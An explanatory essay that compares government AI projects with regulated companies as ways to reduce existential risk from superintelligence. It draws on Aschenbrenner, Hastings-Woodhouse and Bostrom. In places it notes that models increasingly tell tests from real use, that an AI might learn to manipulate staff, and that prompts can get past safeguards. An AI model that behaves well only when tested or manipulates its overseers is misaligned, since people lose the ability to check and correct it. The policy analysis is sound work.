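# Can Governments Be Relied On to Reduce Existential Risk from Superintelligence Better Than Commercial Projects?

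## What governments and companies could each do about the risk

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but some of the people best placed to judge think it is close. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it. Among people who share that worry, some want governments to build superintelligence or hold it back, and others have more confidence in companies that work under public rules.

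Most writers expect superintelligence to be preceded by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The gap between the two could be short because an AGI could do AI research, and Wang's warning was largely about models that improve themselves in this way. Whoever controls the first AGI may therefore also control the first superintelligence.

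An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if everyone survived it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. That is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a better figure.

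The word "superintelligence" has a second meaning in Washington, where President Donald Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The Super Intelligence Force, described in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is a task force on AI policy, and the 297 projects counted in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) apply AI to science. A bill before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is closer to the usual sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's definition covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also any AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The second criterion is danger rather than ability, so it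 could cover a system well short of superintelligence.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The first route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers shape a system by rewarding the behavior they want, but they have no simple way to see what goals it has acquired, so they test it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. If the system is far more capable than the people who supervise it, they may be unable to correct the misalignment once they notice it.

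Outsiders can also misuse a system that works as its developers intended. A terrorist group or a hostile state might steal it, or get past its safeguards with prompts, and use it to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

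The remaining route is seizure of power by whoever controls the system. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A superintelligence that could do their work would remove that obstacle. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for seizure of power. A comparison of governments with companies needs one, because this is the risk where it matters most directly who owns the system. A company would have to overcome a state to seize power, whereas a government already commands the army and the police.

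Ownership affects the other two routes less directly. State and private laboratories face the same technical problem of alignment, and differ mainly in how long they can work on it and whether anyone will stop them when a test goes badly. A government can protect against theft with guarded sites and counterintelligence, while a company that sells access to the public has to let strangers use its system. Reducing one risk can increase another. Locking the only superintelligence inside a military facility would make it harder for outsiders to misuse, but would also give the people who run the facility the kind of control that makes a seizure of power possible.

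### Why a developer may accept too much risk

A developer keeps much of the gain from moving fast and bears only part of the loss if things go wrong. Suppose it can finish a system now or spend another year on safety. Finishing now earns it an extra $10 billion and is worth another $20 billion to its customers, half of whom live in its own country, but it also adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10,000 billion. The developer's owners would bear $100 billion of that loss, which is everything they have. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

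The developer gains 10 and expects to lose 1% of 100, which is 1. It comes out 9 ahead. Everyone together gains 30 and expects to lose 1% of 10,000, which is 100, so the world is 70 worse off. The highest added risk worth taking is the gain divided by the loss, and the answer depends on whose gains and losses the decision-maker counts:

| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Highest added risk worth taking |
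|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Its government, if its citizens bear a tenth of the world's loss | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The same government, if it also values a military lead at 80 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Everyone affected | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

A company's owners bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe that would kill them too, because their share includes their own deaths but not everyone else's. Lawsuits cannot make them bear the rest, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and no one would be left to sue after an extinction.

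The two middle rows show why government ownership would not automatically reduce the risk. A government that cares about its citizens counts far more of the loss than a company does. But it may also count gains that a company would not, such as a military lead over a rival state, and in this example that brings it back to the company's 10%. The lead is worth nothing to the world as a whole, because the rival loses what the state gains. Real governments are also run by particular leaders, whose own stakes may differ from those of their citizens.

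The example doesn't explain every case. Some developers care about people who will never own their shares, and would count more than the 100 in the example. They may still go ahead because they believe the added risk is tiny, in which case the problem is their estimate, not their incentives. Even a careful developer has a reason to hurry if a rival would finish anyway, a problem that formal models of racing address.

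Company law offers a partial remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. In the table's terms, directors of such companies can count more of the loss, but the law does not specify how much more. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost money.

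Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and each of its seven co-founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company told investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". Legal experts worry that a listed company will find it harder to delay a risky model if the delay would hurt its share price, but Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to confirm this.

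### Builder, regulator, party to a treaty

A government can act on the risk in three roles. As a builder, it owns or directs the development of AI, regardless of who employs the staff; this is what "state project" means. As a regulator, it decides what other developers may do. It can require tests, ban a kind of system, or create a legal monopoly, under which only one authorized body may do a certain kind of work. As a party to a treaty, it accepts limits in return for other states doing the same, and must then enforce those limits on its own laboratories and companies.

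A government can regulate AI strictly without building any itself, as the US government would under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the training of systems above a threshold of computing power (initially 10²⁵ operations) until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is still in committee.

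Defenders of state projects point out that a state can forbid competitors, depends less on sales, and can make treaties. Only the point about sales concerns a government's role as a builder of AI, rather than as a regulator. A government that employs no AI researchers can still close the private laboratories on its territory and sign treaties. If a government opens its own laboratory alongside five private ones without restraining them, it adds a sixth competitor. A more modest argument for state projects is that building may indirectly help a government regulate, since officials who have trained such systems know better what to look for in other people's.

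Companies have fewer tools than governments. A company can postpone a release, spend more on safety research, tighten its security and turn away dangerous customers. It cannot make a rival do any of these things, and it has no authority to inspect a laboratory in another country.

Every company works under some government's law, so the disagreement is over what governments should do. They could let several companies compete under light rules, or require those companies to get a license for each large training run. They could grant one company a legal monopoly and keep inspectors on site. A state could give its own project a monopoly at home while racing another state abroad. Or governments could agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now, and verify each other's compliance.

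### From private firm to state ownership

Ownership is also a matter of degree. Soft nationalization covers the wide range between a commercial project, which investors own and which is funded by their money and its sales, and a state-owned laboratory. Under soft nationalization, the government controls companies through contracts, orders, licenses or shareholdings without fully owning them. The main instruments work as follows.

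- Orders under defense law can make a company serve the state first; in the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to fill government orders ahead of other customers'.
- A license requirement makes it unlawful to train or release a system without official permission, much as drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine.
- A contract buys work or access on the government's terms, which can include secrecy and security clearances, and it gives the government more influence the more of the company's income it supplies.
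- A shareholding gives the state a claim on profits and, if the shares carry votes, a voice in decisions; a "golden share" carries a veto over major decisions without a majority stake.

A government can take more control by appointing a company's executives or buying most of its shares, as the United States did with General Motors in 2009. The term "nationalized" is vague when the state is less involved. Many industries sell to the state and file reports with it but are not called nationalized. The term makes more sense where officials can change what a company builds or when it releases its products.

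The reasons to expect this middle course in the United States, instead of a takeover, are mostly practical. Google and Meta have integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business, and separating them would bring years of litigation. A takeover would also be very expensive, since Anthropic's employees alone hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Many officials also believe that private competition gave the country its lead. And a government that mainly wants secure laboratories and first use of the results can get both through the instruments described above. A takeover is still possible after a disaster or during a war, when governments have accepted expense and disruption that they would refuse in ordinary times.

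Government shareholdings in AI companies went from a theoretical idea to a subject of negotiation in 2026. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating a 5% stake for US sovereign funds.

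Whether such a stake would improve safety depends on its voting rights. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants public stakes to be passive, with capped or suspended voting rights, because a government that is at once shareholder, customer and regulator may be lenient with a company it partly owns. That concern is well founded, but a passive stake gives the government no say over safety and still adds to what it earns when the company moves fast. In the table above, only the gain column increases. The golden share, which Kim mentions among current proposals in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, would do more to reduce existential risk because it would let a government block a decision that threatened public safety, though whoever governs at the time would control that veto.

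### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Companies build the leading AI models. The White House met signatories of its voluntary AI accord on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the guests as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the others all develop their own large models. Their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese laboratories, which are companies with strong government support. Kalash describes China's AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project, so the line between private and state direction is harder to draw there.

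No government openly acknowledges running its own frontier AI project. The closest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project when it began in 2025. It aims to speed up science with AI, and it relies on companies for the AI. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the firms that supply it with tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

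Funding is also short. Federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to the program, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The program's director, Darío Gil, says that funding limits what it can do. No government is known to have a project at the frontier, though a secret one is possible. Anyone who argues for a state project there therefore has to consider the transition to it as well as the result.

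### What it would take to rely on either

Relying on governments more than on companies would require reason to expect that government projects would carry a lower total risk from all three routes. A state project that halved the risk of misalignment but tripled the risk of a seizure of power might increase the total, depending on how large each risk was to begin with.

One would also need reason to expect safe conduct to continue after leaders and interests change. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, so one bad year can outweigh many careful ones. For example, an arrangement that carries a 0.1% risk in each of nine years and then 5% in the tenth, under a reckless successor, has a total risk of about 5.9% over the decade. A mediocre arrangement that carries 0.5% every year is safer, with a total risk of about 4.9%.

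Neither companies nor governments can currently show that their policies on this risk will last. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if a majority of the voting shareholders agrees. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally to neutralize the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. US policy could also change. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, but the next president could revoke it without asking Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the lawmakers behind the superintelligence bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

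## The case for a government project

A state can outlaw private AI laboratories, fund its own with taxes, and negotiate with other states. People who want a government to build superintelligence argue that these powers would let it work more slowly and safely than companies do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes one version of this case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to run such a project safely but takes no position on whether anyone should start one.

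### Outlawing rivals

A leading company can delay only as long as its lead over the next developer lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that three American laboratories are each a month apart and the nearest foreign one is nine months behind the leader. The leader can spend one extra month on safety work before an American rival catches up. If the government merges the three, or closes the two behind the leader, the remaining laboratory can spend nine months. Aschenbrenner calls this spending "some of our lead", and points out that private laboratories could do it only by coordinating with one another.

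Hastings-Woodhouse applies the same reasoning to rules for pausing development. AI companies publish safety frameworks that name abilities at which they would pause until they had better safeguards. But Anthropic's framework, as she describes it, let the company lower its requirements if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A project without domestic competitors could adopt one set of thresholds and keep to it, which she considers a key advantage of centralization.

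The argument holds only if the state can find and stop private developers, foreign developers are well behind, and the project uses its spare time for safety. In the example, a foreign laboratory only one month behind would eliminate the monopoly's benefit. Officials might also spend all nine months on extending the lead instead of on safety.

### Paying with taxes

A company pays for its next model with sales of the current one, or with money from investors who expect sales later. Every month it delays a release costs it income. A government could keep a model in a closed laboratory for years and still pay the staff.

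This claim assumes that legislators will fund years of work that produces few visible results. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars once officials understand what is coming. But in his own account of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000, and his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Congress refused $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which suggests that legislators are still hard to persuade. Once they have spent a great deal, they may want results before the next budget vote, which would give the project its own deadline.

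The claim also assumes that the state does not want to sell what it builds. In November 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, and added that "the upside of that should flow to the government as well", according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). He was talking about computing facilities, not a state AGI project, but a government that earned money from its AI would have some of the same reasons to hurry as a company.

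### Bargaining with other states

No company can promise China that American AI development will stop. The US government could make that promise if it controlled all AI development on its territory, and could ask for the same in return.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies bargain from a position of strength. They would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively, and in return other states would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His models are Atoms for Peace, an American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a bargain that begins when the American project finds that it cannot continue safely. The project stops, tells China why, shows evidence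 of the danger if it can, and proposes a treaty. Aschenbrenner's bargain requires a clear American lead, while hers requires both governments to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Either bargain could fail if a later government abandoned it.

An older argument from online forums about AI risk concerns the number of parties. Two states have a better chance of cooperating than a crowd of unregulated developers, because each can watch the other and respond to what it does. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating on any single occasion but both do worse if both cheat. Suppose two states decide every year whether to hold back or race:

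- If both hold back, each gains 3 that year.
- If both race, each gains 1.
- If one races alone, it gains 5 that year, but the other then races in every later year, so both gain 1 from then on.

Racing alone gains an extra 2 now but loses 2 in each later year. If the chance that the contest continues for another year is *p*, the expected number of later years is *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good as racing when that number is at least 1, which is true if *p* is at least 50%.

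An agreement not to race is harder to maintain with more developers. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in a given year, and the chances are independent, two developers will both keep it in about 90% of years, but ten will all keep it in only about 60%. Punishment is also harder to target, because if one of the ten starts racing again to punish a cheat, it also threatens the eight others that kept their word.

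The argument is weakest in its assumption about the payoff for winning. If racing alone brought a payoff of 21 instead of 5, *p* would have to be at least 90%. A state that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might not fear any later round. States may also want things that companies do not, such as military dominance, which would raise the payoff further. The argument would also apply to two governments that strictly licensed their companies, since they too would be two parties, so it favors government control of AI development more than government ownership.

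### How a state could create the monopoly

The United States has created a legal monopoly over a dangerous technology before. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the laboratories and factories that the army had built during the war. The Commission became the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and of the plants that produced it. Nobody else could make atomic weapons without its authority. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing the material. Lawyers call information on these subjects "born secret" because the Act restricted it from the moment someone produced it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

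As an exception, the Act let universities and companies own research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. A law on AI might copy this by letting anyone train small systems and reserving training runs above some threshold of computing power for the state.

Eight years later, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private firms build, own and operate reactors with a license from the Commission. It also let them see some of the restricted information and patent civilian inventions. The Commission still owned the nuclear fuel, which private firms could not own until Congress allowed it in 1964, and the government kept its monopoly on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow a similar path, with military uses reserved for the government and private civilian uses allowed once the most dangerous period has passed.

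Three differences would make the 1946 model harder to apply to AI:

- In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything that Congress reserved for it. Today companies own the laboratories and the chips, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes.
- A uranium plant leaves physical evidence of what it has produced. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors at a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one.
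- A power reactor is a different machine from a bomb, so Congress could open one to business and keep the other. A single AI model may be able to do both accounting and weapons design.

A president could try to get much of the same effect without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first and control how suppliers distribute scarce materials, services and facilities among buyers. The government could claim so many advanced chips and data centers that nobody else had enough for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could amount to a ban in practice, without nationalizing any company. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Congress has usually renewed the Act's main powers for only a few years at a time, so a monopoly that relied on them would be less secure than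 one with its own law.

Officials have already threatened to use the Act against an AI company, though not for safety reasons. In early 2026 the War Department suggested that it might invoke the law to make Anthropic accept the government's terms for military contracts, according to Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*. The government could therefore use the same power to force a cautious company to sell as well as to stop a reckless one.

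### Protecting models from theft

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights of a superintelligence and has enough chips to run it has the superintelligence too. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. If China stole the weights, the United States would lose its lead and the extra time for safety work that the lead would have provided. The American laboratory's precautions would no longer matter much, because China would decide how carefully to use its copy.

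He wants researchers to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, to work in rooms built for classified information, and to have less freedom to leave their jobs. The government would guard the data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop theft by a determined state.

That finding supports government help, which does not require government ownership. Private arms manufacturers keep secrets under government rules. State control also does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the government laboratory that developed it.

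Secrecy can also obstruct the agreements that a state project is supposed to make possible. The 1946 Act cut Britain, a partner in the wartime project, off from most American atomic research, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A treaty on superintelligence would require more openness than that, because each side would want to check what the other was doing. And people outside a secret project would find it hard to notice someone inside using it to seize power. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He proposes involving Congress from the start and having the Senate confirm key officials.

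### Who supports a government project

Supporters differ in how firmly they hold the view, and only some of them want a government project in order to slow down.

Altman's support is tentative. Futurism reported that he said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added "I obviously don't know" and that such a project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He also said that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important, which is compatible with keeping OpenAI private. His remark matters mainly because he runs a company that such a project might absorb, as he gave little explanation of why a government would do better.

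Aschenbrenner is much more confident. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". No such project is known at the end of 2026, but the period he gave has not started. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He thinks the Defense Department will deal with this venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect the army to employ the researchers.

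He also argues that the project would be the only sane option, mostly because of espionage and competition with China. Safety is another reason, since he doubts that startups under commercial pressure can be trusted to decide whether to delay a dangerous training run. He would also rather put superintelligence under a government chain of command, restrained by courts, elections and military law, than leave it to a chief executive. But his project is meant to win a race, and he admits that he is not confident the government would be competent.

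The case for a government project that most worries cautious readers is that the United States should race to acquire AGI first. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. They wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first.

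The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as usually defined. It asked for government money and priority to speed up development, which would use the second advantage of a state project but give up the main benefit of the first.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants public ownership for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and asks why people who believe this keep building it. He argues that the public cannot see into the laboratories and has to wonder whether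 the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he explained that he wanted the owners to receive nothing. He called the matter "a sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act. This plan faces large legal obstacles. The Constitution gives owners a right to compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman's complaint about secrecy also applies to his own remedy, because the public would see even less of a project run like Aschenbrenner's than it sees of the companies.

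Milder forms of public ownership also have supporters. Kim describes proposals for the government to play a larger role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data, along with AI models for national defense, code-breaking and nuclear fusion. The precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation founded in 1933 to develop a river basin and supply electricity. Some Republicans have become more open to the government owning shares in companies, a change Mike Masnick mocked in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

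### Conditions for a safe project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about what would make a centralized American project less dangerous. She warns that a careless or insecure project could do more harm to national security than leaving development to companies.

She gives the project three priorities, although she says in her summary that there are four. It should keep measuring how hard alignment is, for example by checking whether methods that reduce deception in small models still work in larger ones. It should keep open the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence is bad. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without using violence or provoking an attack. She concedes that this last task may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

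Her seven safety features would restrict the government to different degrees.

| Feature | What the project would do | What the government would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities quickly and give dissenting staff a hearing | Legal protection for employees who raise an alarm |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt training, and resume only after a safety case | Delays at times it has not chosen |
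| Board oversight | Have experts approve or refuse major steps | Binding refusals, under an act of Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check safety practices and estimate the chance of catastrophe | An inspector with access to its secrets |
| Geopolitics division | Track foreign progress and plan for crises | Intelligence that may weaken the case for speed |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | Eventually, checks on its own data centers |
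| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up AI research | Slower progress than its systems would allow |

The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders through a system like CRITIC, which US agencies use for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

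A junior researcher who saw signs of danger could also stop a training run immediately by alerting a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

The burden of proof would fall on researchers who wanted to resume or go further. They would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before the project's own staff use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, a supermajority of the board would have to agree to continue.

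She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. A project that followed the rule would probably have to pause, possibly for a long time. Her version conflicts most sharply with the Commission's on this point, because a government that founded its project to beat China would have to let the project stop while China continued, or persuade China to stop as well.

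The geopolitics division could make that decision less frightening by finding out how close the rival was. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the division from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster. The division would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

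A government could pay for the geopolitics division and the verification project much as it pays for other intelligence and research. Staff could run the reporting system and the research plan under ordinary management, as long as their leaders wanted them to. The board, the auditors and the rules on resuming work are more demanding, because they are useful only if they can overrule the officials who created the project. An agency can cancel its own internal rules when they become inconvenient, so she wants the board's powers written into an act of Congress, which is harder to cancel.

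American nuclear law shows how unusual such a board would be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a license to a power plant, and most of the plants it oversees belong to companies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's own weapons sites, but the Energy Department only has to respond to its recommendations and may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse is asking the government to accept, for its most valued military project, binding control of a kind it has mostly imposed on others. One partial precedent is the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, whose nuclear plants need licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission like any other operator's, though they produce electricity rather than a military advantage.

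## The case for companies working under public rules

People who prefer private development of AI want governments to regulate the laboratories as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial power plants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one version in detail, in which companies build AGI, investors in any country can buy shares in them, and the host government sets safety rules and promises not to seize the companies. He intends the model for the years between today's AI and full superintelligence, and thinks people may need very different institutions after that.

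Much of Bostrom's model already exists. When he wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta had public shareholders but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not, so most people could invest in those three only indirectly. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to the model. He suggests that the model may be mainly useful as a reason to resist proposals, such as nationalization, that would lead away from it.

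### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's fullest example is a publicly traded American company he calls AGI Corp. Investors from any one foreign country could hold up to perhaps 20% of its shares. The US government could insist on vetting the technical staff, forbid a product it considered unsafe, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met the government's standards. Bostrom also wants the board to meet more often than the boards of other large companies and to have its own means of checking on management.

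Some shares would carry far more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, which would give countries a reason to accept it. Some class C shares could go to founders. The numbers are only examples, but with votes this unequal, wide ownership may give most shareholders little control. A founder with one class C share would outvote the holders of 999 class A shares. Bostrom would prefer votes, as well as profits, to be widely spread.

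The company would also need protection from its own government. The US government would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. In case a promise is not enough, Bostrom suggests learning from the special legal structures that oil and mining companies use when they invest in unstable countries. He also describes a technical safeguard. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly use it to send a signed message to the company's American data centers, which would shut down unless at least four messages arrived. No single country could shut them down, but any six could do so by withholding their messages if they thought the US government was violating investors' rights.

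These protections matter for existential risk because a careful board or a public-benefit charter is useful only while it remains in place. But one of them, Bostrom's proposal to put some data centers and model weights abroad, would give thieves more places to attack and make it harder for the US government to enforce an order to stop. He would disperse the data centers only as far as security allows, which might not be far for a company close to superintelligence.

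### A monopoly without state ownership

A single developer with a long lead has room to slow down, which is a large part of the case for a state project. Bostrom's strongest reply is that a government can create such a developer without owning it. The government could require a license to develop AGI and issue only one. It could exempt the licensed company from antitrust law so that the company could buy its competitors, restrict other firms' access to chips, and press foreign governments to ban rival projects. He concludes that, to a first approximation, "the same options for suppressing competition" would be available as in a state project.

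The United States has done something like this before. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 led to the creation of Comsat, a company with private shareholders and a national monopoly on international satellite communications. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

Bostrom's reply removes much of the argument for state ownership. The American leader would have the same lead over foreign laboratories, and the same time for safety work, whether the government owned it or only licensed it. A licensed monopoly would still lose income by waiting, but less than a company with competitors would. If its next model would earn $50 billion a year, a year's delay would cost it $50 billion, whereas a company with competitors might lose its customers for good. Bostrom admits a possible exception, since China might give up its own project more readily for a joint international one than for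 an American company.

The reply does not help the version of Bostrom's model in which several companies compete. He concedes that a leader has less room to pause when others are close behind. He takes no side on whether one company or several would be better. He reasons that competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like earlier technologies, but that its development may need close coordination if it could produce a misaligned superintelligence. People who worry about existential risk believe it could, so they would need either a single company or rules that slow all the companies at once.

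### Two vetoes

At AGI Corp, a dangerous step would need the agreement of both the company and the government. The board could decide not to train a model, and the government could forbid training that the board wanted. In a state project, only the government would have to agree. Bostrom calls his arrangement a "dual veto". *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) presents it as a protection against extreme concentrations of power. In comments on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom applies it to misaligned AI as well.

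Suppose the company and the government would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both will approve it 30% of the time, so the second veto adds no protection.

The company and the government would probably make many of the same mistakes, since both would read the same test results and both might want to beat China. Bostrom expects that lawmakers could not write rules quickly enough if AI advanced very fast. Officials might then have to work inside the company, or sit on a board that monitored it continuously. This would let the government use its veto in time, but officials who spent every day with the company's managers might come to share their views.

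Giving both the company and the government a veto over releases also works only if the government is willing to use its own. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new American models, so in ordinary cases the company alone decides whether to release one.

A state project could have a second veto if Congress gave its oversight board the power to refuse major steps, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. But officials would presumably choose its members, whereas shareholders elect a company's directors and can sue to protect their right to do so. So a president could probably fill a public board with allies more easily than a company's.

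### Property law and foreign shareholders

Bostrom prefers company law to a new institution because people have used it for a long time and know how to enforce it. A body designed for AGI would face its first serious test when the stakes were highest. Shareholders would also have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, so a president who tried to seize AGI Corp would face opposition from pension funds, foreign governments and many of the richest people in his own country.

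American arms manufacturers show that a government can control companies closely without owning them. The government is the main customer of firms such as Lockheed Martin. It grants or withholds security clearances and stations staff in their plants to monitor production. The firms have kept their independence partly by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more vulnerable because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for job losses. He therefore wants more people, especially influential ones, to have a financial interest in the companies' survival.

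Governments might be less eager to race against a company if their own investors held shares in it. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to China, and that racing harder would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 40% but bring extra effort and danger equivalent to a loss of 9. If Chinese investors own no shares in AGI Corp, racing harder gains China 10, which is more than the loss, so it races harder. If they own a fifth of AGI Corp and would receive 20 if the company won, winning is worth only 80 more to China than losing. Racing harder then gains China 8, which is less than the loss.

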